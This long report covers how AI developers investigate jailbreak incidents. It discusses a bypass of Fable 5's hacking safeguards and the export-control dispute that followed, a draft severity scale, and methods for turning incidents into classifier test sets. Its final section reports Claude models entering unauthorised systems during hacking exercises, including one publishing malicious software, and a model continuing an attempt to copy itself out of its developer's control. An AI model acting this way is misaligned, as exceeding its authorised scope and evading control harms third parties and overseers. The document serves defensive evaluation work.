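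The 30-day log retention period is also short. It was long enough for Fable 5, which was public for only three days before the shutdown, because the first conversations would have stayed in the logs until about July 9, after the investigation had ended. But if a researcher waits 90 days to report a bypass, the developer can search only the last 30 days and can't tell who used it in the first 60.

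Anthropic's account of the incident doesn't mention a search for other users of Amazon's technique. The result of such a search would have been worth publishing. Finding no other users would have weakened the suspicion about a China-linked group, but it couldn't have ruled that suspicion out, because attackers can reword their requests or use accounts that look ordinary.

### Replaying the input on current safeguards and weaker models

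The tester next runs the input against the current safeguards to find out whether the bypass still works. Anthropic's new classifier stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's testers thought well of the safeguards that the department had found inadequate in June, but the public knows their opinion through Anthropic.

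A different replay is more useful for judging severity. The tester gives the same task to weaker models that anyone can use, and if they produce the same answer, the bypass has given an attacker little. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It also reports that all eight models it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said other public models could find the flaws without any bypass. That matters because if an attacker had to jailbreak those models too, the capability wouldn't be freely available.

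Anthropic hasn't published the number of attempts or the success rates. A weaker model that finds a flaw once in 50 tries is much less useful to an attacker than one that finds it every time.

The comparison also covers only the flaws Amazon chose. If they were easy, all the models would find them, and the result wouldn't show whether the same rewording could get Fable 5 to find much harder ones. In an invented example, a tester applies the technique to 40 easy flaws and 40 hard ones. Fable 5 finds 38 of the easy flaws and a weaker model finds 37, so the bypass appears to add nothing. But Fable 5 finds 18 of the hard flaws and the weaker model only 2. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it doesn't describe a test on harder code, which would have been the best way to settle the argument with the government.

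### Anthropic's severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading hacking-related jailbreaks. It was developing the scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A grader scores a jailbreak on four axes. The last column of the table applies them to Amazon's finding, using the published facts.

| Axis | Low score | High score | Amazon's finding |
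|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Available tools do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth: how many different targets or tasks it works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack | Above zero, since it worked on several flaws |
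| Ease of weaponization: how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | Mixed, with a simple request but several manual steps |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, kept confidential | Already public, or nearly so | High, especially after the press coverage |

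Capability gain depends on whether the output would help an experienced hacker, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the user has to be at prompting language models. Capability gain is also lower if many of the answers are wrong and the attacker needs expert knowledge to pick out the right ones.

The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. But if capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks gets CJS-4, and a harmless database attack from a common tutorial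 gets CJS-0.

Graders can raise the calculated level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. They might raise it when a jailbreak is narrow and unreliable but has exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software, when the developer can't fix the jailbreak quickly, or when combining it with another jailbreak makes it much more dangerous. A simple sum needs some correction like this because it could give a low total to a jailbreak that works only once but does enormous damage.

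The rule stops a developer from lowering a bad final score, but the developer can still choose low scores for the individual axes. Capability gain is the most tempting axis to score low. Amazon's technique was easy to use and became widely known, but those scores don't count if the developer sets capability gain at zero. The result then depends on the comparison with weaker models, which Anthropic ran itself in this case.

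### When the baseline moves

Capability gain depends on what attackers can already do when the jailbreak is graded. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In two of its three examples, someone jailbreaks a hypothetical model that month and gets it to find the flaw. No other tool could have found it then, so the jailbreak is severe. In the third, a present-day model finds the same flaw after a jailbreak, but every security scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the level is CJS-0.

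This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but a jailbreak's score can fall even if the safeguards haven't improved. Discoverability, by contrast, usually rises over time, since a technique that was confidential in June may be on social media by August. A severity score should therefore include a date and a list of the tools and models the grader compared the jailbreak with. Developers should also regrade old incidents before using them to set priorities.

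If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, the baseline rises, and jailbreaks of other companies' models score as less severe because attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Each company's scores could improve while attackers became more capable. The scale measures how much one jailbreak adds, so graders shouldn't use it to measure the total danger.

### Rival schemes and adoption

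A few days earlier, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed its own four axes in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026): universality (how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on), depth, unlocks (how dangerous the answers are) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique). Three roughly match Anthropic's. The main addition is depth, which separates a jailbreak that works for one question from one that survives a long conversation, or a long job in which the model uses tools. AISI, for example, jailbroke Fable 5 for single questions within hours and partly extended the attack to longer tasks within days.

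Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the draft to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to score software flaws from 0 to 10. A high CVSS score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected computer matters. The US government stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for its agencies. Resilient Cyber expects similar trouble with jailbreak scores, because the same technique is much more dangerous against a model that controls live computer systems than against a customer service chatbot.

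He also argues that companies shouldn't own the scale that grades their products, and suggests merging it with a broader scoring system for AI flaws from the security organisation OWASP. He acknowledges being a founding member of that project, but his objection to self-grading is a good one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave share it, although they support Anthropic's scale. They want developers to publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals.

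The security company 0DIN also scored jailbreaks before Anthropic did. Its paper *Quantifying the Unruly* presents a framework that rates them by severity, flexibility and real-world impact.

In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described its scale as an early draft, and no later version seems to have appeared. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to write it, but neither they nor OpenAI appear to have published scores using it yet. Anthropic's statement in September that it had found no "critical-severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1 presumably refers to CJS-4. Until other developers adopt the scale, readers can't use its levels to compare one company's incidents with another's.

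### The dispute over the recall

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's case in a post on June 13. He said a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak of the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and issued the export controls "reluctantly" after he refused. An unnamed source who knew the government's thinking told Axios that the administration would never have imposed the controls if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, and that the company was "overly confident".

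Anthropic replied that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company had said at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible, and had designed its safeguards to make most jailbreaks narrow and the rest expensive. It argued that nobody could release a new frontier model if the government applied the same standard to the whole industry.

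The evidence about other models supports that argument. By 2025, AISI had jailbroken every model it tried, and CNAS notes that in April 2026 AISI found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours. Before June, Commerce had never used these powers to restrict an AI model. An administration official responded, according to Axios, that the other models didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set.

Anthropic was therefore judging the bypass by what it had produced, which was a few flaws and one demonstration that weaker models could match, while the government was also considering what the safeguards were holding back. Anthropic had itself said that Mythos-class hacking skills were too dangerous for general release, so Fable 5 was safe to offer only as long as its safeguards worked. If researchers could get past them within two days, officials had some reason to wonder what others would find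 with more time.

That concern justified a fast investigation, but hardly a demand to fix the problem or withdraw the model within 90 minutes. By that evening, Anthropic had confirmed that GPT-5.5 could do the same work. CAISI could have spent a few days testing the technique on harder code to see whether it worked for anything more dangerous. In the meantime, Anthropic could have blocked the affected kind of request, which would have annoyed programmers but left the model available for everything else. CNAS lists several responses short of cutting off the public, from patching a jailbreak to limiting access to users with verified identities.

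The decision may have involved more than a disagreement about one bypass. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. If these concerns drove the decision, better evidence about Amazon's jailbreak might not have changed it.

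The government has published little that would help outsiders decide. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed it and said the law didn't require them to.

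About 100 outside security professionals sided with Anthropic in an open letter against the controls, according to *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026). They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and named GPT-5.5 and Kimi among the models that can do similar reviews. Their experience with those models is relevant, but Moussouris says the colleagues who signed hadn't read Amazon's paper. She had read it because Anthropic chose her, and an unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw her as a partisan Democrat. Both sides would have had more reason to trust a reviewer they had agreed on before the incident.

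Some critics objected mainly to the process. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner accepts that export limits on frontier models may sometimes be right but wants clear rules and consistent standards. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress hadn't designed the underlying powers for publicly accessible AI systems. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it uses a transparent process set out in law.

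When Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited a new evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That wording could reflect either improved safeguards or a judgment that the first decision had gone too far. By then, Anthropic had also made commitments, including one to detect and address security risks proactively, DW reports. Because the fix and the commitments came together, the decision to lift the controls doesn't establish how serious the original bypass was.

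CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to handle future reports through a standing process. They would reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test the jailbreak on other companies' models and grade its severity before the government chose a response. Had this process existed in June, testers who didn't work for Anthropic would have given officials a comparison with weaker models.

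## Turning one bypass into a set of test tasks

After a developer confirms a bypass and changes the safeguards, resending the original prompt shows only whether the system now blocks that exact text. Someone who rewords the prompt, or uses the same trick to ask for something else, may still bypass the safeguards. The tester therefore creates a set of incident-derived tasks, which vary the attack but stay close enough to the original to test the same weakness.

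The incident may also come from the developer's own monitoring, for which Anthropic uses more powerful classifiers than the ones that check live conversations.

### The Rapid Response experiment

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) introduced jailbreak proliferation, the generation of many attacks from a few observed ones, in *Rapid Response*. They took six kinds of attack, including ciphers and gradually escalating conversations, and gave the defence as few as one successful example of each. A language model summarised how the example worked and wrote attacks in the same style for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per kind of attack. For the most successful defence, they retrained a classifier that reads the user's input on these attacks and harmless prompts from real users.

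They then attacked three guarded models, including GPT-4o, using harmful requests that hadn't appeared in training. With one observed example of each kind of attack, the retrained classifier cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% for attacks of the same form. It cut the rate by 93.6% for altered forms, such as a different cipher.

The number of variants made the biggest difference. The average attack success rate across familiar and altered attacks was 12% with no variants and about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts to generate variants of each kind of attack. Peng and colleagues repeated the smaller sets until they matched the largest in size, so the improvement came from variety, not extra training. A stronger generator helped less. Replacing the weakest generator with the strongest lowered the attack success rate by about 40%, and some stronger generators did no better than weaker ones.

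In a weaker defence from the same study, a language model wrote text patterns that matched the observed attacks and their variants. One example was enough to cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but the patterns lost much more of their effect against altered forms than the retrained classifier did. Testing only on close copies would have greatly overstated how well the patterns worked.

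The researchers made the altered forms by modifying the same six methods, so the 93.6% doesn't show how the classifier would handle a new kind of attack. The harmless prompts in the test also came from the same collection as those in training. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the refusal rate was low partly because the classifier had adapted to that collection.

They trained on the generated variants but tested on separate attacks, made by running the original attack programs on new requests. A developer with a single report rarely has such a program. Without one, the tester has to use the variants for both training and testing, and so must make and divide them carefully.

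### Removing personal data

A reported conversation may contain the user's name, a customer's medical details or the address of someone the attacker meant to harm. The tester should remove these before adding the conversation to a test set, because the set may later go to contractors, other companies or the public.

The tester can delete the details or replace them with invented ones. Deletion is simpler, but blanks may make the prompt look odd to the classifier or remove the detail that made it believable. Replacing a real name with an invented one keeps the prompt's form. Either way, the tester should check that the cleaned prompt still gets through the old safeguards.

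The usual mistake is to remove names and account numbers, which software finds easily, but leave a combination of facts that still identifies someone, such as a rare illness and a small town.

### Separating the technique from the request

A jailbreak prompt combines a harmful request with a technique for getting it past the safeguards. In Amazon's report on Fable 5, the request was to find flaws in some code, and the technique was to word it as repair work. If a test set always pairs the same technique with the same request, testers can't tell from a good score whether the classifier has learned to recognise the request or the technique.

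*Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors that read a model's internal activations, found this problem in a public collection of 850 attack records. Each attack added a computed string of text to a request, but the underlying request was the same in every record. The researchers rebuilt the set with 850 different requests in the same attack format. They also ran the requests without the added string as a control, because a request that gets through in plain form shows a gap in coverage rather than a jailbreak.

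A technique may stop working when the tester moves it to a new request. The researchers reused the strings without tuning them again, so some of the 850 may no longer work as attacks. Other techniques can't be cleanly separated from the request. For example, rewording a request as repair work changes what the user is asking for, and it is only possible for requests that have a defensive version.

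The developer also has to decide whether to flag a jailbreak technique even when the request is harmless. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), which describes Meta's guardrail software, includes a test set that measures whether a classifier detects jailbreak techniques, regardless of whether the content is harmful. On that test, the classifier should flag a harmless question written in a jailbreak's format, but a developer who wants to block only harmful requests would count that flag as a false positive. The tester needs to know which rule applies before generating any tasks, because it determines the expected answers.

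### Generating variants of each

The tester replaces the original request with others from the same part of the written policy and some from other parts. A language model varies the technique by rewriting the framing around the request. Combining ten framings with 40 requests produces 400 candidate tasks.

The main choice is how much the variants may differ from the original bypass. A classifier can pass by memorising phrases if the variants are too similar to it. If they differ too much, they become a different attack, and the incident is no longer evidence that the attack works.

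A developer can set the limit by writing it down. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, that updates a safety classifier from live traffic. For each new technique, Sangfor's security team writes a description, specifies what doesn't count as an example, and supplies at least 30 examples. A language model derives rewriting rules from these and applies them to plain requests from a pool of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless ones. Having 30 examples makes the technique easier to tell from one user's writing style. A developer with a single report can search its logs for more examples.

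Generators often drop the harmful request when they write variants. Peng and colleagues found many such cases, including a variant that was supposed to ask for a bomb but instead asked for a device to warn the neighbourhood of an emergency. If that variant stays in the test set with the label "harmful", a correct answer will count as a bypass. Some models also refuse to write certain variants, which is one reason Ming and colleagues use three models from different companies.

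### Keeping the real bypasses

A candidate should stay in the set only if the request is still harmful and the safeguards in force at the time would have let it through.

Whether a request is harmful depends on the policy as well as the wording. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that older models answered a considerable share of the requests in one public benchmark without any jailbreak, and that newer models still answered some. This may be because current safety policies no longer cover some of those requests. The reviewer should therefore check each request against both the policy at the time of the incident and the current one.

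According to *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026), a harmful answer that strays too far from the request doesn't count as a successful jailbreak.

General questions like "Is this harmful?" work badly when a harmful and a harmless item differ only in purpose. Ming and colleagues found that a general-purpose model judge tended to flag both a betting guide and a warning against gambling, or clear both. Their system turns the security team's written description into two checklists, one for finding harmless items labeled harmful and one for finding harmful items disguised as harmless.

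The tester then runs the remaining candidates through the archived classifier at its old threshold and keeps those that get past it. If the classifier also reads answers, the tester needs the old model too, because a different model might write an answer that is easier to detect. Without this filter, the set would contain many variants that the old safeguards already blocked, and the new safeguards would score well even if the fix did nothing. But the filter also biases comparisons between the old and new versions, because it selects cases where the old version failed.

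If the verdicts vary from run to run, the tester has to decide how many failures are enough. Ming and colleagues use a similar filter to choose training examples. They run the deployed classifier eight times on each item and mark the item as hard if any verdict is wrong or the average confidence is 80% or lower. An item that the classifier gets wrong 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one error in eight runs (1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 0.57). This filter suits training, where borderline cases are useful. For a test task, it makes more sense to require that the old safeguards fail in most runs, because otherwise the set will contain many attacks that they usually stopped.

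### Harmless look-alikes and near-duplicates

Like any jailbreak test, the set also needs harmless look-alikes, some with the same framing and others on the same subject. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) similarly recommends pairing each condition with a matched control in tests of AI agents.

When Ming and colleagues add a new jailbreak technique, they make 20–30% of the harmless test items near-misses, which are difficult because they closely resemble harmful requests. The rest are ordinary requests that use the new technique. When they add a new harmful subject, they make every harmless item a near-miss on that subject. Otherwise the classifier could pass the test just by recognising the topic, and would then block, for example, people who ask how to quit gambling.

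Near-duplicates make a set look larger and the results more precise than they are. The tester has to choose how similar two items may be. If the tester compares whole prompts, a long framing can make prompts with short, completely different requests look alike, and the tester deletes useful variety. The comparison may also miss duplicates that differ only in formatting. Comparing framings with framings and requests with requests is better. The tester should also check whether the test set overlaps with the training set or with any data used to set the classifier's threshold.

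### Splitting by attack family

If the tester divides the set at random, nearly every test item will closely resemble a training item. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates scores, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. With a random split, a classifier scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 99.6% of the time. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, this fell to 91.2%. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

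The classifiers had partly learned to recognise where a prompt came from. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the source dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could often label a prompt correctly from its source alone. A test set built from incidents has the same weakness if a language model writes all the attacks and real users write all the harmless prompts. The tester can avoid this by having the same model write both.

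Holding out a whole attack family is a stricter test, but the result still depends on what else the training and test sets share. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector on four families of attacks that try to extract a model's system prompt, leaving each family out of training in turn. The detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false positives. This result is more impressive the more the families differ, but all four had the same goal. The harmless prompts for training and testing also came from the same pool, so the detector may have learned to recognise that pool.

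The tasks built from a single incident usually belong to one attack family, which should stay on one side of the split between training and testing. It is safest to train on the whole set and test on families from other incidents, or to keep the whole set for testing. A tester who needs to use the set for both can divide it by framing and by request. This shows how well the fix works within the family, but not whether it stops other kinds of attack.

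### Recording version and origin

Each task needs a record of:

- the incident it came from and the date
- the versions of the model, the classifier and the policy at the time
- the framing, the request and the model that generated the variant
- who judged it harmful, and how often the old safeguards let it through
- whether it is for training or testing

Public collections often lack much of this. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt attacks and defences, assembled 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and labelled them by source and tactic. But the source label can refer to a dataset, a combined collection or an attack method, so it doesn't always identify the original event. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that most datasets also lack dates. It provides 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. With dates, a tester can train a detector on one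 month's attacks and test it on the next month's.

### From one report to a finished set

Suppose a user reports that a role-play prompt got a chatbot to write a phishing email aimed at a bank's customers. The figures in this example are invented.

The tester replaces the names in the report and confirms that the cleaned prompt still works. They then collect 54 requests for help with fraud, including the original, and send each one without the role-play. The old safeguards let four through, so the tester reports those separately as gaps in coverage and keeps the other 50. A language model writes more versions of the role-play framing, bringing the total to 24.

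| Step | Harmful tasks left |
|---|---|
| Combine 24 framings with 50 requests | 1,200 |
| Remove those that reviewers no longer consider harmful | 1,000 |
| Keep those the old safeguards let through in most of five runs | 432 |
| Drop four framings that nearly repeat others | 360 |

The remaining 20 framings fall into five styles of four framings each. The tester assigns three styles to training and two to testing, and divides the requests in half, which gives four groups of tasks. If the 360 tasks are spread evenly, the two groups with training styles have 108 tasks each and the two with testing styles have 72 each.

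| | 25 training requests | 25 new requests |
|---|---|---|
| 12 training framings | 108 for training | 108 for testing |
| 8 new framings | 72 for testing | 72 for testing |

The tester also writes ten harmless requests for each of the 20 framings, such as a role-play in which a bank employee warns customers about phishing. Reviewers remove 20 of the 200 because they fall inside the safety margin. The other 180 are split by framing, with 108 for training and 72 for testing.

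Suppose the new safeguards block 106 of the 108 tasks that combine a training framing with a new request, but only 47 of the 72 that combine a new framing with a training request. The classifier has learned the old framings but not the technique behind them, so the developer needs more varied framings, and adding more requests would help little. A random split would have hidden this, because every framing would have appeared in training. If the new safeguards also block 11 of the 72 harmless test items, up from four under the old ones, the fix has made role-play noticeably worse for ordinary users.

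If the 72 hardest tasks were independent, a perfect score on them would put the 95% upper bound on the bypass rate at about 4%. But they use only eight framings, and if all the tasks with the same framing succeeded or failed together, the bound would be 31%. Generating more requests with the same framings wouldn't fix this, so the tester would need more framings, and preferably a second report.

### Six rounds of updates at Sangfor

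Ming and colleagues provide the best available evidence on how this works in a real product. Between April and June 2026, they updated Sangfor's classifier in six rounds, each for a different threat that had got past the version then in use. Three of the threats were jailbreak techniques. The other three were harmful subjects the classifier hadn't learned to recognise, which users asked about in ordinary language without needing a jailbreak.

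For each threat, the team built a test set from live customer traffic. According to the paper, the sets contain harmful items that the classifier missed and harmless items that it wrongly flagged. When traffic contained too few harmless items, the security team wrote some. The test sets exclude the examples used to generate training data.

The scores in the table are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and combine the share of harmful items the classifier catches with the share of items it flags that are harmful.

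| Threat | Harmful items | Harmless items | F1 before its round | F1 after its round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 1,039 | 898 | 72.68 | 96.65 |
| False claims about territory | 2,034 | 1,795 | 24.62 | 98.98 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 128 | 56 | 70.00 | 99.21 |
| Help with gambling | 357 | 399 | 59.97 | 98.61 |
| Role-play | 1,260 | 643 | 87.33 | 98.44 |
| Mathematical notation | 413 | 497 | 68.67 | 97.00 |

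After the sixth round, the classifier still scored above 96 on all six sets, and its results on six general safety benchmarks were mostly about the same as at the start. Each round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when people did the whole job. Over the same period, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a less widely used language, and the security team took over.

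The "before" scores don't fit the description of the test sets. If the sets contained only the deployed classifier's mistakes, that classifier should have scored zero. The original version was the one in use for classical Chinese, and it scored 72.68, so either the sets include many items it handled correctly or its verdicts vary a lot between runs. A mixed set may be closer to real traffic, but it measures something different from a set of confirmed bypasses.

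F1 can also hide whether a fix caught more harmful items or flagged fewer harmless ones. On the role-play set, Sangfor's original classifier caught 97.38% of the harmful items but flagged 66.87% of the harmless ones. The version updated for role-play caught 97.70% and flagged 1.71%. Nearly all the improvement came from flagging fewer harmless requests, so a tester who looked only at bypasses would have seen almost no improvement. On gambling, however, the share of harmful items caught rose from 42.58% to 98.88%.

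Ming and colleagues also tested the classifier on three sets of published attacks that use the same techniques, to check that it hadn't just adapted to Sangfor's own traffic. Its final F1 scores were between 92.36 and 97.08. But those sets have no harmless items, so every alarm is correct and F1 is higher than the share of attacks caught. A score of 92.36 means that the classifier caught about 86% of the attacks. The update clearly helped on unfamiliar versions of each technique, though less than the F1 scores suggest.

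In the gambling and role-play rounds, training on only the hardest examples gave an F1 score eight or nine points lower than training on hard examples plus some easy ones. Training on the full generated set worked about as well as the mixture, so filtering mainly saved computation.

People still confirm every threat before a round starts. Ming and colleagues keep this step partly because attackers could otherwise poison the process, for instance by flooding the system with misleading examples until the classifier learned to block a competitor's name or ignore a real attack.

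### When only a description survives

Testers often have a news story or database entry about an incident but not the prompt. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, tried to build tests from such descriptions. Kong searched two public databases of AI incidents for words such as "child" and "teens" and found about 250 incidents, 90 of them relevant. Thirteen described people using AI systems in education. A language model used each of these incidents' titles and descriptions to write five harmful prompts that the user might have sent, 65 in total. Kong added 65 safe prompts about education.

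Three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier, caught only 48% to 51% of the 65 unsafe prompts. The best and worst versions differed by about two prompts, which is too few to rank them. The prompts also came in groups of five, each from a single incident, so they amount to fewer than 65 independent observations.

The low scores are also hard to interpret. Of the 65 unsafe prompts, 37 concerned cheating at school. Llama Guard classifies requests against a set list of hazards, and if cheating isn't on that list, letting these prompts through was correct. Kong acknowledges that the definition of "unsafe" is vague and wants teachers and other specialists to help refine it.

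Without the original input, the tester doesn't know the wording, the earlier conversation or how many times the user tried. Kong told the generator to write openly harmful prompts and to avoid innocent ones like "solve this problem". But a student who cheats with a chatbot may well just paste in the homework question. So the generated prompts could be easier to recognise than the real ones, and a classifier that blocked every generated prompt might still miss what the students did.

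The jailbreak technique is lost too. *SSP-Bench* (2026) also generates test prompts partly from incident reports, and its instructions specify direct requests without role-play or other framing. Such prompts are a reasonable test of whether a safeguard covers the kinds of harm in the reports, but not of whether it withstands a jailbreak. The tester also can't check whether the old safeguards would have let the real prompt through, because the tester doesn't have that prompt.

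Missing details also make agent incidents hard to reproduce. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* describes 12 failed attempts to reproduce one incident. They failed mostly because the incident report left out what had led the agent to the harmful step. Tasks built from descriptions are still useful for finding gaps in a policy. The tester should label them as reconstructions and report their results separately from those of tasks built from a saved prompt.

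### Publishing the tasks or keeping them private

Sangfor's team has published all nine of its test sets, six from its own traffic and three from published attacks. Ming and colleagues point out that researchers who describe new attacks rarely release test data, so others can't easily check whether their own safeguards are vulnerable. With a public set, outsiders can also look for wrong labels and rerun the developer's test.

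However, they need the policy as well as the prompts. None of the eight open classifiers that Ming and colleagues tested scored above 28 on the territory set, while the best scored 93 on classical Chinese. Sangfor's categories follow the content rules of the country where it sells the product and include damage to that country's reputation. A foreign developer whose classifier ignores a false claim about a border may be following its own policy correctly.

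The strongest reason against publishing the tasks is that working jailbreaks help attackers. The developer may have fixed its own system, but the same technique could still work on other systems. As with any public test set, developers could also train on the tasks. If personal data gets into a public set, nobody can reliably take it back. Ming and colleagues drew their sets from customers' traffic and don't describe removing personal data before the release.

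A test set built from one company's failures is also a poor basis for ranking companies. Similarly, *LlamaFirewall* gives no competitors' scores on its jailbreak set because Meta had tailored the set to differ from its own classifier's training data.

For most incidents, the best compromise is to publish the harmless look-alikes, the policy, the number of tasks and a general description of the technique. The developer could share the working prompts privately with other affected developers and a body such as AISI. After the affected companies have had time to fix their systems, it could publish the prompts whose answers wouldn't be very dangerous. For weapons, even the plain requests may reveal too much, so the developer should keep them private and let outside specialists inspect them.

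A private test set can still end up in training data. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a mechanism Anthropic relied on to exclude data had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into training data. A developer with a private held-out set should therefore search its training data for the tasks before each test and replace any it finds.

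## Re-creating an agent incident as a repeatable test

An agent incident builds up over many steps, unlike most bypasses. In the most serious incident that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions during a hacking exercise and published malicious software on PyPI, a public repository of Python programs. Each action depended on what the model had already done, what its tools returned and whether it had inferred that the systems it had reached were real. To re-create the incident, a tester has to reproduce those conditions and count how often a model repeats the behavior.

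### Four incidents in hacking exercises

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. All four began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did. ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests* attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

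| Model | Runs | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | Lost its target, broke into an unrelated system and stopped when it recognised a real company |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Made its target unreachable by accident, tried eight times to give up, then entered a third party's system |

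Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 old transcripts after the Hugging Face incident. That search missed some transcripts with internet access, and the fourth incident was among them. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Finding all four again is a useful check, but a scan that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

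METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

### Recovering the transcript and choosing a restart point

The tester needs everything the model could see at each step, including its instructions, its earlier reasoning and every result from its tools. In a long run, the system replaces older text with summaries to save space, which can change the model's behaviour. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. By the time the model published the software, it almost never said yes, but after the second summary it said yes about 40% of the time. Outsiders rarely have such complete records, but Anthropic has published this transcript.

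The tester then cuts the transcript at a chosen point and has a model continue from there. The most useful point is usually just before the harmful act, while the model can still decline. Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 run at action 67, where the model was about to commit to its plan, and the Opus 4.7 run at action 1,816, where the model first found the real company.

A late restart saves computation, but the model also inherits more bad behaviour. Anthropic measured this by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

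*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier example of the same problem. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 would generally continue an attempt to copy itself out of the company's control once it believed it had started one. A test that begins midway may therefore overstate how often a model would start the behavior on its own. The alternative is to rebuild the whole exercise and run it from the beginning, but this takes more work and may never reach the situation that caused the incident.

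### Simulating the tools

A tester can't let the model act on live systems, because it might repeat the harm. Testers usually replace those systems with a second language model that reads each command and writes a plausible result. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how convincing such simulations are in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw the real ending of a session next to a simulated one and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time.

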